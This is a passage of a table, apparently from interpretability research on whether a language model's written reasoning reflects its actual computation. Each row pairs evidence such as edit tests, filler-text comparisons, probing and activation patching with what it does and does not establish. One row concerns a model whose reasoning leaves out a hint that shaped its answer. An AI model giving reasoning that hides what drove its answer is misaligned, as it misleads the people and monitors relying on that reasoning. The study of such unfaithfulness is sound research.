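| Valid steps, answer follows edits, hint not mentioned | The text is part of the cause and leaves out another part | Whether the hint also shaped the steps |
| Good results on familiar problems, poor results on new variants | The model can solve the familiar type | Whether it lacks a general method or makes mistakes in applying one |
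| Unrelated writing helps as much as relevant steps | The content of the steps isn't needed for the gain | What the model does with the extra computation |
| Probe finds an intermediate result, patching it has no effect | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses another copy of it |
| Answer ignores text edits but follows a patch | The network uses an internal result that doesn't depend on the edited text | How the network computed that result |
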